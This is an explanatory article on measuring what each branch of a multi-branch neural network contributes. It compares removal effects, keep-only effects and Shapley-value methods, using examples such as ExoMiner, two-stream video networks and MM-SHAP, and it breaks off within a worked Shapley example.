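# Occlusion and branch ablation in multi-branch neural networks: what removing a component shows and what it does not

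## Multi-branch networks and the question of what each branch contributes

A multi-branch neural network has two or more parts, called branches, that work in parallel, each on its own data, before a later step, called fusion, combines their results. For example, one branch might process an X-ray while another processes the patient's laboratory values. The data that enter a branch are its input stream. When the streams differ in kind, as an image and a table do, researchers call them modalities.

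Engineers build networks this way because different kinds of data benefit from different processing. People then want to know how much each branch contributes. A hospital may want to know whether a scan is worth its cost, and an astronomer may want to know which measurement led the network to reject a planet. A common method is to remove one branch from the trained network and see how the output changes. Whether this answers the question depends on what "contributes" means, and the word has several meanings in this literature.

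### Where branches occur

A neural network computes in layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the layer before. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) defines a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to parallel information that is still passed to later layers.

The influential paper *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) used two streams to identify the action in a short video clip. The spatial stream receives a single still frame. The temporal stream receives ten consecutive optical flow fields, which record how far each point in the picture moved horizontally and vertically from one frame to the next. On UCF-101, a benchmark of about 13,000 clips in 101 classes, the spatial stream alone identified 73.0% of actions correctly and the temporal stream alone 83.7%, while averaging their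 outputs gave 86.9%. The term "two-stream" has since broadened, and the survey *SMART-Vision* (2025) applies it to any action-recognition system that learns appearance and motion along separate data paths.

In medicine, the branches usually receive different kinds of data. *iStructTab* (2026) pairs images of skin lesions with a table of data about each case, and *Vision-Core Guided Contrastive Learning for Balanced Multi-modal Prognosis Prediction of Stroke* (2026) adds text as a third input. Branches can also receive two views of a single recording. *ExoMiner* (Valizadegan et al., 2021) is a classifier that predicts whether a periodic dip in a star's brightness comes from a planet passing in front of it. One branch receives the brightness over the whole orbit, in 301 points, and another receives a close-up of the dip, in 31 points. Both views come from the same light curve, so they share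 much of their information.

Some networks have branches without separate inputs. The first two layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, run as two separate halves because its designers had to spread the work over two graphics processors. InceptionV1, another image classifier, has nine blocks of four parallel paths each. Voss and colleagues report that such branches tend to specialise. One half of AlexNet's first layer came to detect black-and-white edges and the other half colour, and the same split appears when researchers train the network again. In one InceptionV1 layer, all 30 curve-related detectors are in a single branch that has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. This is some reason to think that branches are sensible components to study, though the specialisation in AlexNet's later layers is so faint that Voss and colleagues find it hard to tell from noise.

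### Where the streams meet

The point of fusion determines how much of the network belongs to one branch and how much is shared by all of them. For example, Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman (2016), in *Convolutional Two-Stream Network Fusion for Video Action Recognition*, joined the same two streams of a video network at different depths and compared the results.

Early fusion joins the raw data. For the video network, this would mean stacking the frame's three colour channels and the twenty optical flow channels into one input for a single network, which leaves no branches to compare. Feichtenhofer and colleagues joined the streams later, after the second layer, and accuracy on the first test split of UCF-101 was 82.25%, no better than the 82.34% that the motion stream reached alone.

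In feature-level fusion, each branch learns features from its own data, and the network then combines them. Joining the streams after the last convolutional layer, where the features are abstract but still keep their position in the image, gave 85.96%. Position matters for distinguishing actions like brushing teeth and brushing hair. The motion stream can detect a hand moving back and forth, and the appearance stream can detect a mouth or hair, but the network can only tell the two actions apart by combining features from the same location.

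Late fusion runs both branches to the end and combines their outputs. Averaging their class probabilities gave 85.94%, practically the same accuracy, with nearly twice as many parameters (181 million against 98 million).

Feature-level fusion comes in several forms. Summation adds the two sets of features value by value. Concatenation puts them side by side and leaves the next layer to weight them. The forms are closer than they look, since that next layer normally begins with a weighted sum of everything it receives:

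$$W\,[x^A; x^B] = W_A x^A + W_B x^B$$

Here $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the features from the two branches, and $W$ contains the layer's weights. Both forms first combine the branches by addition, so the effect of one branch can depend on the other only through the non-linear steps that follow.

Stacking the inputs can reduce accuracy in other fields as well. *H-CNN-ViT* (2025), a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return, gives each type of MRI image its own branch. A single-branch version that stacked the images like the colour channels of one picture lost 3.3% in AUC. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.) Stacking may not account for all of that loss, because the single-branch version also lacked one of the modules that weight the features.

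The fusion terms vary between papers. *MILES* (2025) uses "feature-level fusion" as another name for early fusion, and "joint" or "intermediate" fusion for joining learned features, which it describes as the most common setting. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) calls fusion "early" when it concatenates learned image and text features, "mid" when it joins class scores and "late" when it joins probabilities. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) is closer to the usage above, and adds "hybrid" for networks that fuse at more than one stage. The type of fusion can also limit which data a network can use. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), which built all three types on the same medical records, early fusion had to leave out the clinical text because free text would not fit into the shared table.

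### Taking a branch away, and what to measure afterwards

An attribution is a number that represents how much one part of an input or network contributes to an output. Occlusion and ablation are two families of attribution methods that work by taking something away. Occlusion replaces all or part of an input with an uninformative value and records the change in output. Ablation removes or replaces a component of a trained network without further training. The term "ablation" comes from biology, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with bringing it into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

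Occluding a whole branch is nearly the same as ablating it. Valizadegan and colleagues occluded one ExoMiner branch by setting its input to zero. A branch that receives zeros can still produce a nonzero output, because its layers add learned constants. They suggest that ablation, which would set the branch's output to zero, might give more accurate explanations.

A network built for two streams needs values from both, so whatever is removed must be replaced. The replacement value may be zeros, an average, or data from another example, and the choice affects the result. The full iStructTab model classified 85.17% of skin lesions correctly. When the numerical table entries were replaced with an average and the rest with an unknown category, it reached 83.37%. With another patient's table, it reached 82.38%.

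It remains to say which output should register the change. The candidates are the class score, the probability, the loss and the accuracy. A classifier first computes a class score $s_c$ for each class $c$, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. Accuracy is the share of examples the classifier labels correctly.

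The same branch can affect these outputs differently. A branch that adds 1 to every class score changes each score by 1 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unlike scores and probabilities, the loss depends on the true label, so a branch that greatly raises a wrong class's score also increases the loss. In the late fusion used in *Scalable and Loosely-Coupled Multimodal Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Subtyping* (2025), the final score for each class is a weighted sum of the branches' scores, plus a constant. Replacing one branch's scores with zeros changes the final class score by exactly that branch's term, whatever the other branches contain. The change in probability does depend on the other branches, because softmax comes after the sum.

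Removing the branch with the largest effect on a network's output can leave its decision unchanged, as one example from ExoMiner's published figures shows. ExoMiner outputs a number between 0 and 1, and by default a signal counts as a planet candidate above 0.5. One true candidate, KIC 6543893.1, received 0.498, just below the threshold. Zeroing the full-orbit brightness lowered the output to 0.058. Zeroing the close-up view of the light's position on the sky, which can reveal that a dip comes from a neighbouring star, raised it to 0.768. Removing the brightness branch therefore changed the output more, by 0.440 against 0.270, but left the classification wrong, while removing the position view corrected it.

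Probabilities also compress differences near 0 and 1. For another signal, KIC 9996632.1, zeroing the full-orbit brightness lowered the output from 0.017 to 0.003, a change of 0.014, compared with 0.270 in the position-view case. ExoMiner computes its output by passing a score through a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax. Inverting the sigmoid shows that the score fell by about 1.7 for the full-orbit brightness and rose by about 1.2 in the position-view case, so the smaller change in probability came from the larger change in score. The score before softmax therefore seems better for comparing branches with each other, while probability or accuracy seems better for judging how a missing branch would affect decisions.

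### Four meanings of "contribution"

Even with the output settled, at least four different questions go by the name of contribution.

One question is what the trained network uses on a single example, such as one patient, one clip or one star. For the signal KIC 6500206.1, a false alarm caused by something other than a planet, ExoMiner's output was 0.154. Zeroing the view that shows a possible second dip raised the output to 0.992, so that view had kept the network from classifying the signal as a planet.

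Removing a branch across a whole test set shows how much the trained network relies on it on average. Valizadegan and colleagues found that for 99.12% of the planet candidates in their test set, the full-orbit brightness had the largest effect of the six views they zeroed. This describes planet candidates as a group, and applying it to KIC 6500206.1 would be misleading. The drop in iStructTab's accuracy without its table is also an average, and a small drop can occur even if the predictions for a few patients depended entirely on the table.

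Training a separate model on one input stream shows what information that stream holds, though the full network may ignore much of it. The spatial video stream's 73.0% accuracy, for example, shows how much a single frame reveals about an action. One can also train a second model on what a branch computes. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Multi-Branch Anti-Spoofing Architectures* with a four-branch detector of synthetic speech. They summarised the activity of the detector's components, trained a second classifier on those summaries to tell 13 kinds of fake speech apart, and divided that classifier's output among the components as "contribution shares". The shares describe what the second classifier can read from each branch about the kind of fake, which is a different output from the detector's own verdict of real or fake.

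One way to test a branch is to train the network without it and measure how much accuracy drops. *GIST* (2026), a network for graph data, has three parallel branches. Its designers removed each branch in turn and trained the remaining network ten times with the same settings. Test accuracy fell by 5.0%, 7.9% and 4.3% of the full network's value. The spread across runs was 2.8, 1.8 and 3.7 points, so the results don't show which of the two smaller losses is really larger. The paper, like many others, calls this an ablation, but "retraining" is a clearer name because the new network could learn to manage without the branch.

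Suppose that a scan and a table both reveal a patient's age, but a network trained on both happens to use only the table for this information. A network trained without the table would recover most of it from the scan.

In some designs, removing a branch from the trained network gives the same result as retraining without it. Simonyan and Zisserman trained their two streams separately and averaged the probabilities, so removing one stream leaves the same network as training the other alone. Either way, accuracy drops by 13.9 points without motion and by 3.2 points without appearance. This no longer holds once the layers after the fusion have trained on both streams together. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026), a study of models that combine images and tables, therefore measures both effects. It trains single-modality models from scratch, and it also keeps one modality in the trained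 two-modality model while drawing the other at random 256 times per example.

It is not always clear which of the four questions a published result answers. In the stroke study, the researchers ablated a modality by having the data loader return zeros for it, and they report an AUC of 77.58% with the table alone, 67.12% with the image alone and 49.51% with the text alone. This method can be used on a network that is already trained or while training a new one. The text-only figure would mean in the first case that this network cannot work from text alone, and in the second it would suggest that the text holds almost nothing of use. Some reported "contributions" answer none of the four questions. *Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) describes a system that writes pathology reports and computes modality contributions by averaging the learned gates that mix its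 streams. The paper warns that these values "should not be interpreted as causal measures of feature importance".

### A small example

An example with invented numbers makes the methods easier to compare. It uses a trained network with two branches, A and B, and one input. The network's output is the score of one class before softmax, and a fixed value replaces any removed branch.

| Branches present | Class score |
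|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 |
| A alone | 2.5 |
| B alone | 2.0 |
| neither | 0 |

Branches A and B each achieve most of the joint score of 3.0 on their own. Their individual scores add up to more than 3.0, so any method that divides the joint score between them has to account for the overlap.

The simplest method removes one branch from the full network and takes the change in output as that branch's contribution. Another method, which needs more computation, removes the branch from every combination of branches that includes it and averages the changes. The gradient method measures how fast the output changes when a branch's values change slightly, without removing any branch.

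## The view that removing a branch measures its contribution

Removing a branch is an experiment on the network that compares two runs differing only in whether the branch is present. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases differ in only one respect and have different outcomes, that respect is at least part of the cause. They found the same idea behind 26 existing methods for explaining models.

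A trained network suits this kind of experiment unusually well because its weights stay fixed and it normally gives the same output for the same example. Any difference between the runs with and without the branch therefore comes from the removal.

The method also needs little access to the model and little computation. Occlusion requires no knowledge of a model's structure, weights or gradients, which *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) lists as an advantage over other techniques. Someone can replace an input stream with access only to the network's inputs and outputs, though replacing a branch's output requires access to the network's internals. The method takes one run of the full network and one more per branch, so ExoMiner's six views would take seven runs per star.

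### From brain lesions to erased words

The approach is older than neural networks. In lesion studies, physiologists damage one region of an animal's brain and observe which abilities the animal loses.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognises an object or guesses it from the surroundings by removing parts of the picture. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and a ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

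Removing part of an input can reveal what a network's output depends on, which its most active features may not show. In one picture of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same idea to language. They erased whole words, single dimensions of the vectors that represent words, and hidden units inside the network. Their importance score is the relative change in the loss, averaged over examples:

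$$I(d)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{S(e,\neg d)-S(e)}{S(e)}$$

Here $S(e)$ is the loss on example $e$, $S(e,\neg d)$ is the loss after erasing $d$, and $E$ is the set of examples. (The paper prints the difference in the opposite order, but that version could never exceed 1, and the reported scores go up to 104.)

The score of 104 is for the word "masterpiece" in a film-review classifier, where erasing the word increased the loss by 104 times its original size. A negative score means that the word pushed the network toward the wrong answer. In a negative review that called one performance "revelatory", erasing that word reduced the loss by 90%.

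### The procedure

For a network with a set of branches $N$, let $f(N)$ be the output with all branches present. The removal effect of branch $i$ is

$$r_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The experimenter first chooses where to remove the branch, either at its input stream or at its output just before fusion. The experimenter then chooses a replacement value, which can change the result. For example, iStructTab's accuracy changed when its table came from another patient. Finally, the experimenter chooses which output to record, such as the class score or the probability, and whether to keep the sign of the change.

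A signed effect $r_i$ is positive when the branch raised the output, whereas an absolute effect shows only the size of the change. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (Badger, 2022) used absolute differences and, for classifiers, added them up over all classes. If a two-class classifier's probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, that sum is 0.2.

The last step is to average the effects over examples, where their sign matters most. Suppose removing a branch lowers the class score by 2 for half of the patients and raises it by 2 for the other half. The average signed effect is zero, which suggests the branch has no influence, although it affected every patient's score. The average absolute effect is 2. But absolute effects are never negative, so a branch that only adds random noise also gets a positive average. It seems best to report both averages.

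### Removing the input or the branch's output

Zeroing a branch's input, as the ExoMiner study did, leaves the branch's learned constants, called biases, in place, while zeroing its output removes them too. Take a branch with a single unit that computes

$$h(x)=\max(0,\;0.5x+0.3)$$

and suppose that the fusion step doubles this value and adds it to the class score. For $x=1$ the unit's output is 0.8, and the branch adds 1.6 to the score. Zeroing the input leaves an output of 0.3, which still adds 0.6, so the removal effect is 1.0. Zeroing the output gives a removal effect of 1.6. The difference of 0.6 is a constant that the branch adds even when its input is zero.

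Normalisation layers have a similar effect. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean $\mu$ stored during training, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. A value of zero therefore becomes

$$\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}$$

which is usually not zero.

Removing one branch can also change the features of another if a normalisation layer follows the fusion. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an example's features and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose branch A supplies the values 1 and 3 and branch B supplies 2 and 6. Before any learned scaling, A's values become about −1.07 and 0. If zeros replace B's values, A's become 0 and about 1.63. The measured effect of removing B then includes this change in A.

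In some networks, it makes sense to remove a branch at its output. *DReX* (2025) describes a network that predicts the visual complexity of an image by combining features from two pretrained networks, DINO and ResNet. Both process the same image, so neither has a separate input to withhold. The researchers instead set one network's features to zero and kept the fusion step. The correlation between predicted and actual complexity fell from about 0.958 to 0.931 without DINO and to 0.839 without ResNet.

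Whether to remove a branch's input or its output depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A hospital considering whether to stop taking a scan would want to know what happens when the scan's data are missing, so it should remove the input. An engineer considering whether to delete a component should remove the component's output, including any constant it adds.

### Needed given the others, or sufficient alone

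Removing one branch from the full network is only one way to compare outputs with and without it. The keep-only effect compares a network that has just this branch with one that has none:

$$k_i=f(\{i\})-f(\emptyset)$$

The invented network with branches A and B had a class score of 3.0 with both branches, 2.5 with A alone, 2.0 with B alone and 0 with neither.

| Branch | Removal effect | Keep-only effect |
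|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 |
| B | 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 |

The removal effect measures how much a branch adds to the score when the others are present, and the keep-only effect measures how much it produces alone. Removing B lowers the score by only 0.5, yet B alone produces two thirds of the full score. The removal effects add up to 1.5 and the keep-only effects to 4.5 because the two branches overlap.

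The two measures can rank branches in opposite orders. *Vmem-φ* (2026) describes a three-branch detector that recognises when a network's input differs from normal data. With all three branches, it scored 0.886 at detecting temporal jitter, a disturbance in the input's timing.

| Branch | Score of this branch alone | Score of the detector without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-layer | 0.851 | 0.887 |
| PCA-residual | 0.805 | 0.846 |
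| Spatial | 0.648 | 0.830 |

The deep-layer branch is the best single detector, but the full detector does just as well without it. The spatial branch is the worst single detector, yet removing it reduces the full detector's performance the most. Someone choosing one branch to keep should therefore compare how well each branch performs alone, while someone choosing one to delete should compare how well the detector performs without each branch.

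Viakhirev and colleagues used a keep-only test to check whether the branch with the largest "contribution share" in their fake-speech detector could work by itself. For each of several difficult kinds of fake, they kept only the dominant branch and set the activity of all the others to zero. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech, rose to between 63% and 68%. Random guessing gives 50%. The dominant branch was therefore not sufficient in this network, but a result worse than guessing suggests that missing information was not the only problem. The later layers had trained with all branches active, and zeroing most of them may have caused those layers to process the remaining branch's output incorrectly.

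The effect of removing a component also depends on which other components are present. Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from an image classifier and trained each reduced network from scratch. The full network failed to place the correct label among its five most probable ones for 18.1% of images. Removing two middle layers raised this error rate by 4.0 percentage points, and removing two later layers raised it by 4.3, but removing all four raised it by 32.0. Adding the increases from the two separate removals gives only 8.3 points, so they did not predict the effect of removing both pairs.

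A large removal effect also does not prove that the task requires the removed part. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found that their networks relied heavily on a single dimension of the GloVe word vectors. When they removed that dimension and retrained, another became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop.

### Change in output and change in accuracy

The effects so far mostly concern a network's output. Many studies measure performance instead, and Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned this into a general measure for networks with several modalities. For each test example, they replace one modality with the same modality from a randomly chosen example and measure the loss of accuracy:

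$$P(M)=\frac{\text{Acc}(\text{all modalities})-\text{Acc}(M\text{ replaced})}{Z}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes scores comparable. $Z$ is either the model's own accuracy or the difference between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, clearly relied on both the picture and the question. Its accuracy fell from 68.97% to 36.46% with the wrong picture and to 27.41% with the wrong question.

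On SocialIQ, a dataset where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer about a video is correct, the measure revealed a flaw in the data. One model's accuracy fell from 67.38% to 64.42% with the wrong video, but to 57.11% with the wrong answer text. Gat and colleagues then trained a classifier that reached 68.65% using the answer texts alone. Correct answers tended to sound positive and wrong ones negative, so even an off-the-shelf sentiment detector, not trained on this dataset, reached 66.7%. This is a good argument for removal tests, because a measurement that took little compute led to an explanation that further experiments supported.

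Accuracy alone cannot show that a model does not perceive a modality, although Gat and colleagues also conclude this when accuracy stays the same without the modality. Suppose removing a branch turns ten correct answers out of a hundred into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy is unchanged, although the branch determined whether twenty answers were correct. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in output that don't alter the decision, like the large drop in ExoMiner's output without the full-orbit brightness.

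In one case, other evidence supports the conclusion. A model called CSS answered 83.11% of yes/no questions correctly with the right picture and 82.52% with the wrong one. It also answered "yes" to almost every question that began with "has" or "do", so its answers to those questions can hardly have depended on the picture.

Replacing data with another example's adds another source of cancellation. In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) point out that the replacement data sometimes come from an example of the same class and sometimes from a different class. A picture from another cheerful post may still support the right answer about a cheerful post, while a picture from an angry post may mislead the model. The two cases have opposite effects on accuracy, so Hu and colleagues propose a separate score for each.

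### Branches that detect different faults

A detector of faulty industrial products shows that averaging can obscure a lot of detail even when removal works well. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural faults, which are local damage such as a scratch, from logical faults, which are wrong combinations of normal-looking parts, such as a bag of screws with too few nuts.

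The detector has five branches. One counts objects, two describe the overall composition of the image, and two compare small patches of it with patches from normal products, one by texture and the other by more abstract, "semantic" features. The full detector reached an AUC of 89.0% for logical faults and 95.9% for structural ones. The table shows how many percentage points of AUC the detector lost when each of three branches was removed, so a negative number means that it improved without the branch.

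| Branch removed | Logical faults | Structural faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 3.4 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Texture patches | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Semantic patches | −0.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The counting branch helps with logical faults but slightly harms performance on structural ones, and the semantic patches do the opposite. Averaging over both fault types hides this difference and makes the three branches look about equally useful.

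The fusion rule explains how a branch can do harm. The detector combines the branches' scores $\hat{s}_b$, none of which is negative, as

$$S=\Big(\sum_b \hat{s}_b^{\,6}\Big)^{1/6}$$

A branch can therefore only raise an image's fault score, and it may do so for normal images too. Because the scores are raised to the sixth power, the largest one dominates. If two branches give scores of 2 and 1, the combined score is 2.005, and removing the weaker branch changes it by only 0.005. If both give 2, the combined score is 2.245, and removing either one lowers it only to 2.

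Removing a branch is unusually easy to interpret in this detector because the branches are fixed and the fusion has no learned weights. Removal leaves one term out of the sum, so it needs no replacement value and gives the same result as building the detector without that branch at the same settings.

The effect of removing a branch depends on the test data. On a second dataset, which contains only structural faults, all five branches reached an AUC of 78.4%. The two patch branches alone reached 99.1%, so removing the other three raised the AUC by 20.7 points.

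### From a change in output to a claim about the branch

Without further assumptions, a removal score shows only how much a particular network's output changed on the tested examples under the chosen replacement. More generally, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions along with the scores.

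Stronger claims need further experiments, as in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026). The classifier receives each recording as both a waveform and a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. The spectrogram branch contains 72.1% of the network's parameters, but zeroing its input changed the AUC by only 0.0008.

This result alone shows only that the AUC hardly changed when zeros replaced the spectrogram. To support the claim that the network does not use the branch, the researchers also tested the spectrogram branch without the waveform. Because the network had never received all-zero inputs in training, they repeated the test with average features from the training set and with features from other recordings. The AUC stayed between 0.452 and 0.544 in all three versions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

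The researchers also trained the waveform branch alone to test whether the classifier needed a spectrogram branch. The waveform branch reached an AUC of 0.9409, compared with 0.9412 for the full network. These results do not show whether the spectrogram branch learned anything, since it may compute useful features that the layers after the fusion do not use.

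## The view that a branch must be tested in every combination with the others

The removal effect measures a branch's contribution when all the other branches are present, and the keep-only effect measures it when none are. Some researchers think neither is enough, because a branch's effect can change depending on which others are present, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one combination over the rest. They would measure the effect in every combination and average the results. The usual average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

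The argument entered the study of networks through lesion research. Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues noted in *Causal localization of neural function* (2004) that most lesion studies damage one site at a time. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues pointed out in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) that single lesions often have little visible effect. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra to explain one reason. If one violinist leaves, the other string players usually cover the gap, but if the whole section leaves, the performance suffers badly. Someone who removed the players one at a time might conclude that the strings hardly matter.

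Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues therefore proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). MSA calculates each element's Shapley value from the results of damaging many different combinations of elements. They tested it on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off parts of a brain.

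### Random orders of arrival

A coalition is the set of branches that remain when the experimenter removes the others. If $f(S)$ is the output for coalition $S$ and the network has $n$ branches, the Shapley value of branch $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The square brackets contain the effect of adding branch $i$ to coalition $S$, and the fraction is the weight of that effect in the average.

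Each weight is the probability that branch $i$ joins exactly the coalition $S$ when the branches are added to an empty network one at a time, in random order. This happens when the members of $S$ arrive before branch $i$, in any of $|S|!$ orders, and the rest arrive after it, in any of $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $n!$ possible orders in total. With three branches, A arrives first in two of the six orders, last in two, after only B in one and after only C in one. Its effects in these four contexts therefore get weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

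The two branches of the invented network can arrive in only two orders. A raises the class score by 2.5 if it arrives first and by 1.0 if it arrives second, while B raises it by 2.0 or by 0.5:

$$\phi_A=\frac{2.5+1.0}{2}=1.75\qquad \phi_B=\frac{2.0+0.5}{2}=1.25$$

These values add up to 3.0, the full score, whereas the removal effects added up to 1.5. The values match the full score because the steps in every order lead from the empty network to the full one, so they must add up to the whole change in score.

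### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output with all branches minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two branches that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a branch that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two others, each branch's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two.

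Removal effects also satisfy the last three properties. The extra runs add efficiency, so the case for Shapley values is strongest when someone needs to divide a total among the branches, which isn't necessary for deciding whether to delete one.

Sarpong and Commey outline why only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Any table of coalition scores is a sum of simple tables, each of which assigns a fixed amount to coalitions that contain every member of one particular group and zero to the rest. Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom require an equal split of that amount within the group and nothing for other branches, and additivity requires the shares from all the tables to be summed. For the invented network, the amounts are 2.5 for A, 2.0 for B and −1.5 for the pair, which is negative because the two branches overlap. The Shapley value divides this joint effect equally, so each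 branch takes −0.75, which again gives 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B.

### The number of runs

A network with $n$ branches has $2^n$ coalitions, and each needs one run per example. Three branches need only eight runs, but ExoMiner's six views would need 64, compared with seven for removing one view at a time. Twenty branches would need more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty branches.

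For larger systems, researchers add the units in randomly chosen orders, record how much the output changes when each unit is added, and average the changes for each unit. This estimate is unbiased, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies the method to single neurons and filters, reduces the computation with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to decide what to sample next.

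Testing combinations is harder in the brain, because researchers can't choose which areas a stroke damages, whereas they can switch off any combination of units in an artificial network and then restore them. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* divides the brain into only 12 elements, but these form 4,096 coalitions, and it uses a version of MSA that estimates the values.

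### Experts and neurons as players

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, released MSA as open-source software and applied it to several networks. The largest was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses two of them for each piece of text. The researchers tested the 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

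One expert in an early layer had an exceptionally high value on all three kinds of task. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. The researchers then ranked experts by their arithmetic values and tested the effect of removing them on school mathematics problems, which the model normally solved with about 65% accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

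The ranking clearly separates experts that matter from those that matter less. That separation doesn't show that the ranking was worth nine days of computing. Removing the most important expert alone caused a large drop, so single removals might have found it too.

In a smaller experiment, Dixit and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Removing the 40 highest-ranked neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one. The networks trained without the penalty relied on more neurons.

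The software can also calculate a separate value for each part of an output, such as every pixel of a generated face. Dixit and colleagues used maps of these values to find a group of filters that produced teeth in a face generator. When they removed the group, the generator produced smiles with closed lips.

### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) introduced an influential version in *MM-SHAP* to measure how much a model relies on images and how much on text. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose a model judging whether captions match pictures correctly rejects a caption about a cat under a picture of a dog. If the experimenter deletes the picture, the model will probably still find no match. Accuracy stays the same, which suggests that the picture was unimportant, although the model may have compared it with the caption.

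MM-SHAP doesn't treat each modality as one player. It divides the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and the image into patches, usually 16, and estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each piece. A mask symbol replaces missing text, and zeros replace missing patches. With $p$ pieces, the method samples $2p+1$ coalitions, or 81 runs for a typical picture and caption with about 40 pieces. The text's share is then

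$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs pictures with correct captions and with captions that contain a small error. On the correct captions, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. The models differed in which modality they relied on more, whereas earlier studies had found that models generally rely more on the same one.

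The text share also stayed stable when accuracy fell. In one counting test, LXMERT ranked the correct caption above the false one in 69.2% of cases. In a harder version, where the false captions used small numbers, this fell to 42.6%, while the text share only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that their results for LXMERT contradict those of Gat and colleagues, who found that the model relied more on text. But the 41.9% text share comes from matching captions to pictures, while Gat and colleagues tested question answering. On that task, MM-SHAP gives LXMERT a text share of 51.5%, so the disagreement may come mostly from the difference in tasks.

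Shapley values, unlike removal effects, divide the output among the inputs. The ratio's two sums do not divide it between text and image, because they use absolute values. Two words with values of +2 and −2 count as 4, although together they contribute nothing to the output.

The shares can also depend on how finely the method divides each modality. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show this with a duplicated feature. Suppose the invented network gets a third branch C that duplicates B, so that the score is the same with B, C or both. The values become

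$$\phi_A=\tfrac{1}{3}(2.5)+\tfrac{2}{3}(1.0)=1.5\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac{1}{3}(2.0)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.5)=0.75$$

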